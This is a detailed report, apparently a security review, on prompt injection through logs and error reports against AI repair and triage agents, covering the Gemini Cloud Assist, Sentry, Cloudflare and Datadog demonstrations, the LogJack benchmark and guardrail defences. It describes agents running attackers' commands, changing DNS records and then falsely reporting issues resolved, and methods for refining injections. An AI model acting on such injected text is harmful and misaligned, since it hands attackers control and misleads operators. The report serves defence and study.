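In the CyberWire interview, Pasquini recommends that people confirm any high-stakes action before an agent takes it. This would prevent some damage, but the attacker also anticipates a human reviewer and chooses a remedy that looks like a common, sensible repair.

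The agents added details that made the false diagnosis more convincing. In one trial, the agent's report gave the exact running version of the server software mentioned in the injected text. In another, the agent proposed a downgrade and wrote that the fault had appeared after a recent restart or redeployment. The researchers redeployed the application before every trial, so that detail may well have been true, but it had nothing to do with the errors. A reviewer who checked it could easily take it as support for the diagnosis.

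Pasquini and colleagues expect these added details to help the remedy get past human review, but they didn't test any reviewers. Research on other kinds of automated advice suggests the concern is realistic. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites a review of software that advises doctors, which found that wrong advice led people to make mistakes they might otherwise have avoided. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that a fluent explanation makes advice seem more credible, and that people are especially likely to skip their own checks under a heavy mental load. An engineer trying to end an outage would often be under that kind of load.

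According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance on AI when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A false diagnosis could be easy to check if the agent's report included the original log record, because a reviewer might notice a technical explanation where a username should be. But the agent's summary makes the same text look like a normal report. *Trusting the Tool* also mentions asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation, which reduces over-reliance but takes time during an incident.

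Testing the repair first may not expose the problem. One agent advised trying its proposed software change on a test system before the real one. In the downgrade example, such a test would probably show that the older database works, but not that it has a security flaw. Even if the errors stop after the downgrade, that doesn't confirm the diagnosis, because the attacker may have stopped sending bad requests.

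### From system repair to alert triage

In a SOC, the equivalent is a false but credible explanation of an alert. An attacker might inject text that attributes a series of failed logins to a backup program with an expired password, which would make closing the alert seem reasonable. Pasquini and colleagues argue that their attack "readily" transfers to SOCs, because agents there use similar tools and telemetry, but they leave testing this to future research. Their trials with failed logins come closest to such a test, since a SOC might receive the same alert, but the agent's task was to repair a system, not to decide whether someone was attacking it.

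That difference could make a triage agent harder to fool, since it has to consider hostile explanations from the start. But it also has to use outsiders' text as evidence. A repair agent can usually do without that text, so the researchers' defence, AIOpsShield, replaces it with placeholders.

The closest security tests are Canale's on alerts and Choi and colleagues' on malware, in which the successful cover stories worked much like false diagnoses. Canale also tested a complete detection system with Gemini 4 as the last stage. The attacker targeted alerts from seven attacks and revised the cover stories after seeing the model's verdicts. Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert twice, but each time the same attack had set off another alert that the attacker couldn't influence. A false explanation may therefore have to account for evidence in several systems, including some that the attacker can't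 write to.

Names can also suggest an explanation. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) found that when models mistook harmless activity for an attack, they often relied on the names of programs, scripts and scheduled tasks. In one case, a task's name referred to clearing logs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro called that name the "most damning evidence". An intruder could exploit this to create a decoy. Hiding an attack behind a harmless name seems just as plausible, but these errors don't show that it works.

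Both Canale and Choi and colleagues measured verdicts, but a SOC agent that accepted a false diagnosis might also propose a harmful response, such as switching off a detection rule that seems faulty or isolating the wrong machine. The results from IT repair make this a reasonable concern, but neither these two studies nor Pasquini and colleagues measured how often a SOC agent would propose such a response, or how often an analyst would approve it.

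## Demonstrations against Gemini Cloud Assist and agents connected to Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry

Researchers built or configured most of the agents in the experiments so far, but two security companies, Tenable and Tenet Security, have sent injected text through the logging features of commercial products. Tenable got Google's Gemini Cloud Assist to show a phishing link in its explanation of a log entry. Tenet got coding agents to run commands and change a website's settings after they read records from Sentry, Cloudflare and Datadog. Real products stored the text and delivered it to the model, so these cases show that the attack can work from start to finish. They are weaker evidence of how often it works, because Tenable reported no success rate and the published accounts of Tenet's tests leave out important details.

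### A phishing link in Gemini Cloud Assist

Gemini Cloud Assist is an AI assistant in Google Cloud's web console. The console's log viewer has an "Explain this log entry" button, which sends the entry to Gemini with a prepared prompt. According to Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025), the model read the raw entry, including any text an outsider had put in it.

Tenable played both the attacker and the victim. As the attacker, it sent a request to a Cloud Function, a small program that Google runs when a request arrives, and put injected text in the user agent. Google Cloud copied the text into the log. An invented version of the record might look like this:

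```
service=cloud-function  method=GET
user_agent="[imitation of the end of the record] [message containing a link]"
```

Acting as the victim, Tenable then asked Gemini to explain the entry. Gemini's explanation included the attacker's message and a link to a phishing page. The injected text used structural imitation, the type that worked best on summaries in Pandey and Bhujang's test. Tenable doesn't say whether the message would have worked without the imitation.

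The user could have found the injected text by reading the prompt, but Google's interface shortened it and showed the full version only if the user clicked "Additional prompt details". Probably few people who want a quick explanation of a log entry would look there, and users may trust a link in Google's own console more than one in an email.

Besides the button, any question that led Gemini to look at the logs could trigger the attack, according to Tenable. One example is a question about the most recent run of a Cloud Function. An attacker could make this more likely to work by sending requests regularly, so that the most recent run often came from one of them.

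Tenable also described more serious harms that it did not demonstrate. Gemini Cloud Assist could look up a customer's cloud resources, so an attacker might use injected text to make it list publicly reachable resources or mistakes in access permissions, and put the list into a link. If the user clicked the link, the attacker would receive the list. Tenable wrote that this "should be possible" because Gemini had permission to make the query. Tenable also suggested that attackers could send the same text to every public service on Google Cloud, since they wouldn't need to log in.

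In the phishing test, Gemini repeated a message and a link from a log. The data theft would also require Gemini to run a search that the user hadn't asked for and put the results in the link. It might have done so, but the test is only limited evidence that it would have.

### Google's fix

Tenable's advisory *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* credits Liv Matan with the discovery. According to the advisory, Tenable reported the problem on 19 December 2024, and Google confirmed it on 2 January 2025. Google paid a bounty in February and told Tenable on 5 March that it had fixed the problem. Tenable published the advisory on 19 March, rating the risk as medium. It published a fuller account on 30 September, which also covered two other flaws in Gemini products.

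Google now displays web addresses in log summaries as plain text instead of clickable links. A user would have to copy the address into a browser, which removes the easiest form of the phishing attack and makes the data theft, which was not demonstrated, harder.

However, the fix changed only how the answer appears on the screen. The user agent still goes into the prompt, and the model can still repeat what the attacker wrote there. Some attacks also work without a clickable link. Emerging Evaluations Project's injected text gave analysts an email address to contact, and the SpiderLabs demonstrations used false source addresses.

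Another of Tenable's three findings shows a further limit of blocking links. Gemini's browsing tool sent the user's private data in a request to the attacker's server, so the data leaked without a link on the screen. Google has fixed that flaw too, but an assistant that can send requests needs restrictions on those requests as well as on what it displays.

### Fake error reports in Sentry

In June 2026, Tenet demonstrated an attack it called Agentjacking, in which an agent ran the attacker's code. The attack began with Sentry, one of the error-monitoring services that accept reports from anyone who copies a website's public key.

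Tenet's fake reports included a section headed "Resolution", laid out like Sentry's own advice. With placeholders, one might look like this:

```
error:       [description of an invented fault]
Resolution:  [advice to run a command that installs a software package]
```

The report then reached the agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect a model to outside tools and data sources. Sentry's MCP server is a program that lets an agent look up error reports. When a developer asked a coding agent such as Claude Code or Cursor to investigate recent errors, the agent fetched the fake report and ran the command with the developer's permissions. According to Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026), the package could read cloud keys, GitHub tokens and the addresses of private code repositories.

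These agents fix software rather than triage security alerts, but they work from the same kind of telemetry as the repair agents that Pasquini and colleagues tested. The fake resolution was also much like a false diagnosis, because it answered the developer's question.

Tenet told the agents in their system prompts to treat tool output as untrusted, but they still ran the code. In an interview with TechSpective (2026), Tenet's chief executive, Barak Sternberg, said that an agent treats the planted fix as the result of its own investigation, so it never applies the warning. This is plausible, since cover stories also worked on Canale's triage models despite a similar warning. But the interview doesn't include success rates with and without the warning, so the warning may have stopped some attacks.

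Tenet found 2,388 organisations with exposed keys that an outsider could use to send them fake reports. Probably far fewer are vulnerable to the full attack, which also requires that an organisation's developers let an agent read Sentry's reports and run commands.

The reported success rate was 85%, but it's unclear whether that is a percentage of agents, organisations or separate attempts, so one organisation with many agents might count once or many times. Tenet wrote that it "saw 100+ agents act on injected errors in controlled testing". If those agents were the successes, an 85% rate means Tenet tested about 118 or more. Pinggy, a company that sells networking tools, describes tests on more than 100 consenting organisations with an 85% success rate, which could mean as few as 86 successes. According to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports*,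 assistants at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code.

According to Pinggy, most of the attacks that failed did so because the agent asked for confirmation before running an unfamiliar command. Those agents may still have believed the fake resolution and stopped only because a setting required approval. If so, the attack fooled the model more than 85% of the time.

Tenet has a commercial interest in these results. It sells protection for AI agents while they run, and it concludes that the attack can be caught only at that stage. It also published the Sentry research eight days before its public launch on 17 June (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Other researchers could repeat the attack with their own Sentry account, so Tenet's interest is little reason to doubt that the attack works. The success rate and the number of vulnerable organisations call for more caution because outsiders can't easily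 check them.

### A blocked request that changes DNS records

Tenet presented a broader version, called Ghostjacking, at DEF CON 34 on 9 August 2026. Its best-known example used Cloudflare, which sits between many websites and their visitors and blocks requests that look hostile. Cloudflare's firewall records each blocked request word for word, including the user agent.

The attacker sent a request that the firewall was certain to block. The user agent contained text that imitated the output of a security scanner and reported a problem with the website's DNS records, the settings that direct visitors and email to the right servers. An invented firewall record:

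```
action=block  status=403  source=203.0.113.9  path=/
user_agent="[imitation of a scanner's finding about the site's DNS records]"
```

When someone asked an agent to review the blocked requests, the agent read the false finding and made changes to fix it. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* describes a demonstration in which Cursor changed the record that gives the website's network address and added a record that makes one name an alias for another. Such changes could send the organisation's web and email traffic to the attacker. According to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, the agent then reported that it had resolved the issue.

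The firewall blocked the request, but this helped the attacker because it recorded the injected text among the events that a security team would want to review. An agent that is asked about blocked requests will look for exactly these records, so the text is easy to retrieve. However, a busy website may have thousands of blocked requests, and the published accounts of Tenet's tests don't include how many other records the agent read.

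The attack also required the agent to have two connections to Cloudflare, one that let it read the firewall's records and another that let it change the website's settings. If the agent had only been able to read, the same text might have led it to produce a false report, but it couldn't have changed the DNS records.

Tenet reported that the attack worked 90% of the time against Claude Code running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 in the configuration that Cloudflare recommends. If that figure comes from ten trials, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%. The 90% figure doesn't cover the Cursor demonstration, which was a separate test. The LogJack benchmark, covered in the next section, also tested Sonnet 4.6.

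The wording may also have been refined through repeated attempts. Tenet described using one AI session to write attacks against another. The attacking session used each refusal to find wording that the target would accept. Tenet called this a controlled lab test and had switched off memory, so neither session had information about the other. It is unclear whether the text in the Cloudflare test came from this process.

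An attacker can't see how a company's agent responds, but can partly make up for this by rehearsing. Claude Code and Cursor are public products, so the attacker can practise on a private copy and then send only the injection that worked. In Canale's tests, this kind of feedback more than doubled the number of cases that the attacker got Gemini 3.1 flash-lite to close. The rehearsal wouldn't match the real setting exactly, because the attacker wouldn't know the company's own instructions to the agent or which other records it would read.

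### The Datadog and Sentry variants

For the attack on Datadog, Tenet again used a public key from a website's pages, planting a fake alert that presented a command as an urgent diagnostic step. When an engineer asked Claude Code to check for errors, the agent read the alert and ran the command, which gave the attacker access to cloud credentials.

The new Sentry attack involved two AI agents, Cursor and Sentry's own error-analysis agent, Seer. When Cursor queried Sentry about an error, Seer read the fake report first and adopted the attacker's fix as its own conclusion. Cursor then received Seer's analysis, treated it as trusted and ran the command.

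Antipov (2026), in *Межсетевой экран заблокировал атаку — а потом сам её и провёл*, notes that the second agent followed the command without receiving the original injected text directly. This makes the attack harder to filter, because a guardrail classifier that checked only Cursor's input would be checking what appeared to be an ordinary recommendation from Sentry's own product. The classifier would be more likely to catch the attack if it checked the error report before Seer read it.

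The same problem could arise in a SOC if one agent summarised an alert and a second used the summary to choose a response. Including the original record in the summary would help a human reviewer, but it would also expose the second agent to the injected text.

SC Media and SecurityWeek give no success rates for the Datadog attack or the two-agent attack, so both attacks are best treated as demonstrations of what is possible.

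### How many organisations are exposed

Tenet identified at least 48 organisations, including six Fortune 500 companies, with a Cloudflare configuration that might be vulnerable. Antipov reports that Tenet found them through 73 public documents and estimated from these that more than 15,000 organisations might have a vulnerable configuration. The estimate could be far off, because organisations that write publicly about their agents probably aren't typical.

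Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* begins by stating that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. This figure seems to be based on product use, which the article puts at 42% of the Fortune 500 for Cloudflare and 48% for Datadog. But a company can use either product without letting an AI agent read its logs, let alone change its settings.

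The count of 48 organisations is therefore the most useful figure, although SC Media called their configuration only "potentially susceptible". Tenet would have had to test each organisation's agent to find out whether it would follow the injected text, or whether someone had to approve each change first.

### What the vendors changed

| Product | Reported change | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Cloud Assist | Google made links in log summaries unclickable | Outsiders' text still enters the prompt and can affect the explanation |
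| Sentry | Sentry blocked one string from Tenet's tests | Anyone with a public key can send different wording |
| Cloudflare | No specific change reported | The firewall still records user agents, and an agent with both permissions may act on them |
| Datadog | No specific change reported | Anyone with an exposed key can send a fake alert |

Tenet told Sentry about the first attack on 3 June 2026. Sentry acknowledged it the same day and added a filter that blocks a specific string, but declined to change the underlying design, calling the problem "technically not defensible". The quote comes from Tenet's account of the exchange, as Forkast points out, so it may be missing some context.

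A filter for one string can stop exact copies of Tenet's demonstration and may have been a sensible emergency measure, but it offers little protection against reworded versions. The guardrail classifiers that Pasquini and colleagues tested missed most false diagnoses, so a list of known strings is unlikely to do better.

Tenet also reported the Ghostjacking attacks to Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry in June. It said that everything fixable had been fixed before the talk, but that the platforms accepted they couldn't close the basic gap "at their end". Cloudflare's and Datadog's positions are known mainly through Tenet, which sells the agent-level protection it argues for.

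Tenet found a different kind of flaw in Anthropic's Claude Desktop application. A malicious document could supply an access token from the attacker's own account, and the application's network controls wrongly accepted it, which let data leave a restricted environment. Anthropic fixed this error before the talk. In the log attacks, by contrast, the platform stores and returns the text as intended, and the problem arises when an agent acts on it.

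### Whether the log platform or the agent should handle untrusted text

Sentry held that model vendors and agent developers should deal with the root cause. Vaughan (2026) calls this position "architecturally honest" in *Agentjacking*, because Sentry's service exists to accept whatever errors software produces. Genuine error reports often contain code, commands and suggested fixes. According to Pinggy, Sentry can't tell malicious text from a legitimate report that includes code.

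The argument is even stronger for security logs, because a firewall that deleted suspicious text from blocked requests would destroy evidence that analysts need. The platform also can't tell how dangerous the text will be, because that depends on the agent that reads it. A user-agent string that is harmless to a person reading the log can mislead an agent that writes summaries, and could be disastrous if read by one that can change DNS records. Sternberg accepts part of this argument, noting that Sentry can't see what happens in a customer's agent after the data leaves Sentry's servers.

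But these companies do more than store logs. Sentry built the MCP server that gave the fake report to coding agents, and it built Seer, which endorsed the attacker's fix. Even if filtering incoming reports has limits, Sentry controls how Seer presents its conclusions and could keep quoted text separate from Seer's advice. If Tenet's description is right, Cloudflare recommended a configuration that let one agent both read outsiders' text and change a website's settings. Google ran both the log service and the assistant, so it couldn't have left the problem for another company to fix.

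Log platforms could also include information about where each report came from. For example, Sentry might be able to mark reports sent with a public key, and the software around an agent could then refuse to run commands based on them. A label in the prompt alone would be less reliable, since Ye and colleagues found that models often classify text by its style rather than its tag. None of the vendors has reported trying such a restriction, so its effects on repairs are unknown. It might block many useful ones, because most errors from visitors' browsers are genuine.

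The vendors are therefore right that a log platform can't solve the problem by cleaning its records, but they are still responsible for the agents and connections they build on top of those records. The makers of coding agents share the responsibility, because their software determines whether a command needs approval. But Anthropic and the other model companies can't judge every command for their customers. Sternberg points out that telling a legitimate software package from a malicious one can require knowledge of the customer's business.

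Customers can act without waiting for the vendors to agree. In IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026), outside security practitioners recommend that agents that read logs should not be able to change anything, and that a person should approve any change to DNS settings. Their advice is somewhat credible because following it doesn't require buying Tenet's product. Removing write access barely limits an agent that only explains firewall events, but it limits one that is supposed to contain attacks more, since an approval step can delay the response.

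The same practitioners recommend giving each agent its own account. In Tenet's attack on Sentry, the coding agent acted with the developer's permissions, so an investigator might see only that the developer had installed a package. With a separate account, the records would show that the agent had installed it. To find the fake report, the investigator would still need to know which log entries the agent had read beforehand.

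## Differences between models when agents can run commands

Tenet tested only a few combinations of model and product, so its results can't show whether a different model would have refused. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) gave eight models the same tools and the same records containing injected commands. Llama 3.3 70B ran the injected command word for word in 86.2% of trials, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. Sonnet's result is hard to reconcile with Tenet's Cloudflare attack, which worked about nine times in ten on an agent running the same model.

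### How LogJack works

Shah wrote 42 test records and stored them among realistic content in Amazon Web Services (AWS). Thirty-two of the records contain an injected command, and the other ten are harmless controls.

| Kind of record | With an injected command | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| CloudWatch, the main AWS log service | 13 | 4 |
| Error reports in SSM Parameter Store, which normally holds settings | 6 | 2 |
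| Output from software that builds and tests code | 6 | 2 |
| CloudTrail, the log of actions in an AWS account | 3 | 0 |
| Logs from Lambda, which runs small programs on request | 4 | 2 |

The injected commands would widen someone's access rights, copy data out, change settings or create new cloud resources. Six of them would run the attacker's own code on the machine (remote code execution).

Some of the records are blatant, with a phrase such as "SYSTEM OVERRIDE". Others imitate the notes that engineers leave for each other, or split the command across several lines. An invented record of the imitation type might look like this:

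```
level=ERROR  service=login  message="Permission denied.
Resolution per procedure [invented number]: [command that widens access rights]"
```

Shah assumes the attacker is an ordinary user whose input ends up in an error message. But Shah wrote the finished records straight into AWS, so the benchmark doesn't test whether user input would end up in them. In one published example, the command is in the "Remediation" section of an incident report, which a website visitor couldn't normally write. Real injected text might look less official and succeed less often.

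Each model had three tools for reading the records and two for running commands. The test software intercepted every command before it could run and compared it with a list of dangerous patterns. A trial ended at the first dangerous command or after eight turns. Shah ran every record five times with each model and each of three system prompts, so each combination of model and prompt had 160 trials on the injected records.

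The "active" prompt described a debugging assistant that could run commands to investigate and fix problems. The "passive" prompt added that the assistant must report its findings and not carry out any fixes. The "encouraged" prompt told the model to carry out fixes directly once it identified them. None of the prompts warned that text in the logs might be hostile.

### Results by model

The table gives the results for the active prompt, except in the last column. The brackets hold 95% confidence intervals.

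| Model | Ran the injected command exactly | Ran any dangerous command | Noticed the injection | Ran the injected command despite the passive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% (79.9–91.2) | 99.4% | 0% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% (45.7–61.7) | 88.1% | 6% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% (44.5–60.4) | 62.5% | 9% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% (25.9–41.0) | 41.2% | 9% | 0.6% |
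| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% (10.4–22.2) | 57.5% | 10% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% (7.3–17.9) | 42.5% | 21% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% (4.9–14.2) | 15.6% | 80% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% (0–2.3) | 19.4% | 72% | 0% |

The differences between models are large, but the intervals are probably too narrow. They were calculated as if the 160 trials were independent, but the trials used only 32 records, five times each, and a model often responds the same way each time it reads the same record. GPT-4o, for example, resisted one blatant record in all five trials and obeyed one with a fake procedure number in all five. If the five trials always agreed, Sonnet's result would amount to zero out of 32, and its true rate could be as high as 11%.

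The table is also a poor way to rank AI companies, because GPT-4o was almost two years old when Shah tested it in April 2026, while both Claude models were about two months old.

The weaker models were no less likely to run the most harmful commands. Gemini 2.5 Pro ran the attacker's code in 29 of 30 trials with the active prompt, and GPT-4o ran it in 22. Six of the eight models did so at least five times. Neither Claude model ran it with any prompt.

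Instructing the models not to apply fixes worked well for every model except Llama, which still ran the injected command in 30% of trials. The other models had the same tools as before, so the instruction alone explains why they ran the command less often. However, Shah measured only whether models ran commands. A model that obeyed the instruction might still have recommended the injected command in its report, and an engineer might then have run it.

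Encouraging the models to make fixes had a less consistent effect. Shah reports this comparison only for remote code execution and the harmless records. Successful attacks rose from 22 to 28 out of 30 for GPT-4o and from 5 to 9 for Kimi, but fell from 29 to 19 for Llama. There is no obvious explanation for Llama's drop.

### What "any dangerous command" measures

Sonnet never ran an injected command exactly as written, but it ran a dangerous command in 31 of 160 trials (19.4%). Shah describes these as investigation or repair commands that the model came up with itself under the influence of the injected text. This could be nearly as bad for an organisation, because a harmful change to access rights does damage regardless of who wrote the command.

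The figure may include some harmless commands, because the software identified dangerous ones by matching text patterns. These patterns covered actions such as changing access rights, accessing credentials and performing destructive operations, but an investigator might have a good reason to look at where credentials are stored. Shah calls the patterns brittle and did not check them against human judgement.

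Sonnet ran no dangerous commands in 50 trials on harmless records, so the injected text probably caused many of the 31. Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands in 18% of trials on harmless records and 15.6% of trials on injected ones, so the attacks did not increase its overall rate. They still had an effect, because Opus 4.6 ran the attacker's exact command in 14 of the 25 trials on injected records where it ran a dangerous command.

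Each trial stopped at the first dangerous command. This can lower the exact-match figure, because a model that began with a dangerous command of its own could not go on to run the attacker's. The effect may matter most for Devstral, which ran some dangerous command in 57.5% of trials but the injected one first in only 15.6%. Shah calls the "any dangerous command" figure a lower bound because of the early stopping, but one dangerous command is enough for a trial to count, so stopping early can't lower that figure.

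### Noticing an injection and acting anyway

Shah concludes that detecting an injection and resisting it are separate abilities, because Sonnet and Opus often noticed the attack but still ran dangerous commands. The totals don't quite prove this. Sonnet noticed the injection in 115 of 160 trials and ran a dangerous command in 31. These could all have been different trials, since they add up to only 146. The same is true of Opus, which noticed the injection in 128 trials and ran a dangerous command in 25.

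In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a record as suspicious, removed a web address that would have sent data to the attacker, and then ran the rest of the command, which changed a setting in a production system. Shah calls this "sanitize and execute". The model seems to have treated the address as the whole attack and the remaining command as a legitimate fix. An attacker could exploit this by including something obviously malicious for the model to remove.

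An agent that flags an injection in its report may already have changed something, so a team that tests its own agent should record what the agent did after it raised a warning.

### Fake procedures and harmless records

The blatant records were the easiest for models to resist. Models that caught them often failed on records that cited an invented procedure, as GPT-4o did. Devstral ran a command to widen access rights in all five trials and justified it with "The resolution is documented in the logs".

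This is consistent with Pasquini and colleagues' results for false diagnoses. Shah gives examples but no success rates for each type of record, so it's unclear how much the fake procedures helped. They weren't enough to make Sonnet run a command.

Llama ran dangerous commands in 44% of the trials with harmless records, which suggests that part of its 86.2% had little to do with the attacker's skill. Some of these records describe resolved incidents and the commands engineers used to resolve them. Shah included them to see whether models would run the old commands again. This kind of failure doesn't require an attacker. In a SOC, an agent that repeats old commands might read last month's incident notes and isolate a machine that is now healthy.

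With the passive prompt, none of the eight models ran a dangerous command on a harmless record.

### Why Sonnet 4.6 scored 0% in one test and failed nine times in ten in another

Part of the gap comes from how the two tests define success. If the agent in Tenet's test worked out the DNS change for itself, LogJack would not count that as running the injected command, but might count it as running a dangerous one. It may therefore be fairer to compare Tenet's 90% with LogJack's 19.4% rate for dangerous commands. The gap is still large even if Tenet's true rate is nearer 55%.

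The user's request could also matter. SC Media describes a user asking the agent to review and fix errors, while SecurityWeek describes an analyst asking it to review an event. A request to fix errors would be closest to LogJack's encouraged prompt. Sonnet ran none of the attacker's code in 30 trials with that prompt, so the request alone is an unlikely explanation. It could still have affected milder actions, such as changing settings, but Shah gives no results for those with the encouraged prompt.

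The gap also doesn't seem to depend on DNS changes looking harmless. According to SC Media, Tenet's attack through Datadog also involved Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, and the agent ran a malicious software package. LogJack's remote code execution records had the same aim but never worked on Sonnet.

A third difference is the software around the model. Shah gave Sonnet a short prompt and five simple tools. Claude Code is a finished product with its own instructions, and in Tenet's test it was also connected to Cloudflare. The setting can make a large difference even for the same model. In Anthropic's results for Opus 4.6, as reported by VentureBeat, all 200 attempts failed in a constrained coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking and no safeguards.

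The same results show that repeated attempts help attackers. By the 200th attempt in the graphical interface, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Shah wrote each record once and gave it to every model unchanged. Tenet could revise its text and keep whatever worked, although it isn't known whether it did so for the Cloudflare attack.

A small calculation shows how both results could be correct. Suppose that one injected text in a hundred works on Sonnet, and that such a text works nearly every time. The chance that a set of 32 texts contains at least one of them is

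$$1 - 0.99^{32} \approx 28\%$$

so a benchmark of that size would usually report 0%. An attacker who tried 300 texts would have a 95% chance of finding one, and could then use it again and again. Real texts aren't random draws, since attackers learn from their failures, but that makes the attacker's search easier.

Tailored text therefore seems the most likely main reason for the gap, followed by the surrounding software. Running LogJack's records through Claude Code, and Tenet's text through Shah's test software, could separate the two. The first test would be fairly easy because Shah has published the benchmark. Until someone runs both tests, Sonnet's 0% is best read as a result for 32 particular texts in one simple agent.

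### Models in use in December 2026

None of the eight models LogJack tested is among the strongest available in December 2026, and newer models generally do better on tests of indirect prompt injection. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 is more robust than Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is "significantly more robust" than GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI reports low attack success rates for its own models. In its tests, indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.77% of the time on average, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, notes that OpenAI reported 97.13% robustness for the later GPT-6 Sol. If robustness is simply the share of attacks that fail, 2.87% succeeded. Digital Applied (2026) quotes success rates of 0.41% for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 2.09% for the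 older Opus 4.8 in a coding test with 200 attempts per scenario, in which attackers adapted their text.

The security company PromptArmor reports higher rates in *FrontierBreach*, which adds attacks to tasks from GDPval, a collection of professional work such as analysing a bond portfolio. The attacker's aims include stealing data and installing ransomware. PromptArmor ran each case five times and checked the outcome with fixed rules. Attacks succeeded 34.9% of the time across the first 21 models it tested.

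| Model | Tester | Setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | PromptArmor | Office tasks | 2.4% (±2.2) |
| GPT-6 Astra | PromptArmor | Office tasks | 7.6% (±3.8) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | PromptArmor | Office tasks | 10.0% (±4.2) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | PromptArmor | Office tasks | 33.3% (±6.7) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Agents reading outside content | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | Agents reading outside content | 2.87% |
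| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | Coding, with attacks that adapt | 0.41% |

GPT-5.6 Sol is the most informative entry because it appears twice. Its rate was about nine times as high in PromptArmor's test as in OpenAI's, so the choice of test mattered more than the difference between most of the models near the top. PromptArmor based its attacks on ones it had seen in practice, and says older benchmarks no longer work on leading models. It also works in AI security, so it has some interest in showing that attacks succeed, whereas OpenAI has some interest in showing that they fail.

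The order at the top of PromptArmor's ranking is uncertain too. The percentages are consistent with 42 cases run five times each. If so, Gemini 4 Carbon failed in 5 of 210 runs, and a single case in which the attack worked every time could account for all five. The gap between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 is well within the margin of error.

A model's average score can hide a weak result in one setting. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol got a perfect score in OpenAI's test of connectors, which link the model to outside services, but 0.910 on function calls, where it uses tools that a developer has defined. A custom agent would usually look up log records through function calls.

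Newer models aren't always safer. In PromptArmor's test, attacks succeeded 50.0% of the time on Kimi K3.1 Pro and 31.4% on the earlier Kimi K3. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at 51.4%, was also far more vulnerable than the leading American models. An organisation that chooses a cheaper model for its agents could therefore face a much higher risk than the best results suggest.

These tests cover office work, code and general outside content. TechRepublic lists emails, web pages, uploaded files, code repositories and tool responses as possible sources of the injected text. A log record would reach an agent as a tool response, but it looks quite different from most of these sources, and LogJack's fake procedures relied on how logs look.

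Reco, another security vendor, ran the test that most resembles an injection through a log field. It put a fake internal note in a sales record and asked Fable 5 for help with a follow-up message. The system prompt instructed the model to treat the contents of record fields as data and never follow instructions in them. Fable 5 followed the note anyway and looked up the sales records of an unrelated company. This is one example with no success rate, and the model only ran a search, but it shows that a low attack success rate in a coding test doesn't rule out failures elsewhere.

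The best evidence on how a current model handles security data is still Canale's test of Gemini 4, but in that test the model only judged alerts and could not run commands. The leading models of December 2026 probably run injected commands from logs less often than GPT-4o or Llama 3.3 did, but there is no good basis for a numerical estimate.

A SOC can roughly estimate how well its agent resists injection by running LogJack with the agent's model, prompt and tools. It should also add new records, because Shah's 32 have been public since the spring and developers may have trained newer models on them. A good score could then partly reflect familiarity with those texts.

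## Defences applied to log text and to model output

Besides choosing a more resistant model, a SOC can change log text before the model reads it and limit what the model's answer can do. The usual order of these defences is filters, then software that replaces parts of the text, then the prompt's layout and instructions, and finally any checks on the answer.

### Filters and guardrail classifiers

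The simplest filter searches for known phrases. Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC*, built one into Wazuh, an open-source SIEM. The filter shortens very long text and replaces suspect phrases with a fixed marker before an alert reaches the model. They put 20 injected texts into synthetic alerts, and the filter caught three. A second layer, in which a language model checked each alert against a list of attack types, caught 18.

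Ready-made guardrail classifiers did much worse on LogJack. Shah ran them on every record that the agents read:

| Guardrail classifier | Injected records flagged | Harmless records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield | 1 of 32 | None reported |
| Google's Model Armor | 0 of 32 | None reported |
| ProtectAI's open classifier | 1 of 32 | 1 of 10 |
| Amazon Bedrock's guardrail | Does not inspect what tools return | Does not inspect what tools return |

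Azure detected only one of the 32 records, and that one contained a blatant override phrase. Because the sample is small, Azure's true detection rate could be as high as 16%, which would still be poor.

Yet Shah reports that the classifiers flagged the same injected text without the log formatting around it. The likely reason is their training. A classifier learns whatever distinguishes the examples people have labelled as injections from those labelled as harmless. If the injections are mostly commands typed to a chatbot, the classifier learns to recognise those. Timestamps, service names and error codes make a log record look more like the harmless technical text it has seen. Koetzle and Pasquini, in *Worried About Attackers Compromising AIOps Agents?*, give the same reason for the classifiers that missed false diagnoses.

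Shah did not try the obvious remedy, which is to train a classifier on log records. Such a classifier would probably help with commands in fields where they don't belong, such as usernames. It would help less with repair notes, because a genuine note and an injected one can use the same words, and the text alone doesn't show who wrote them.

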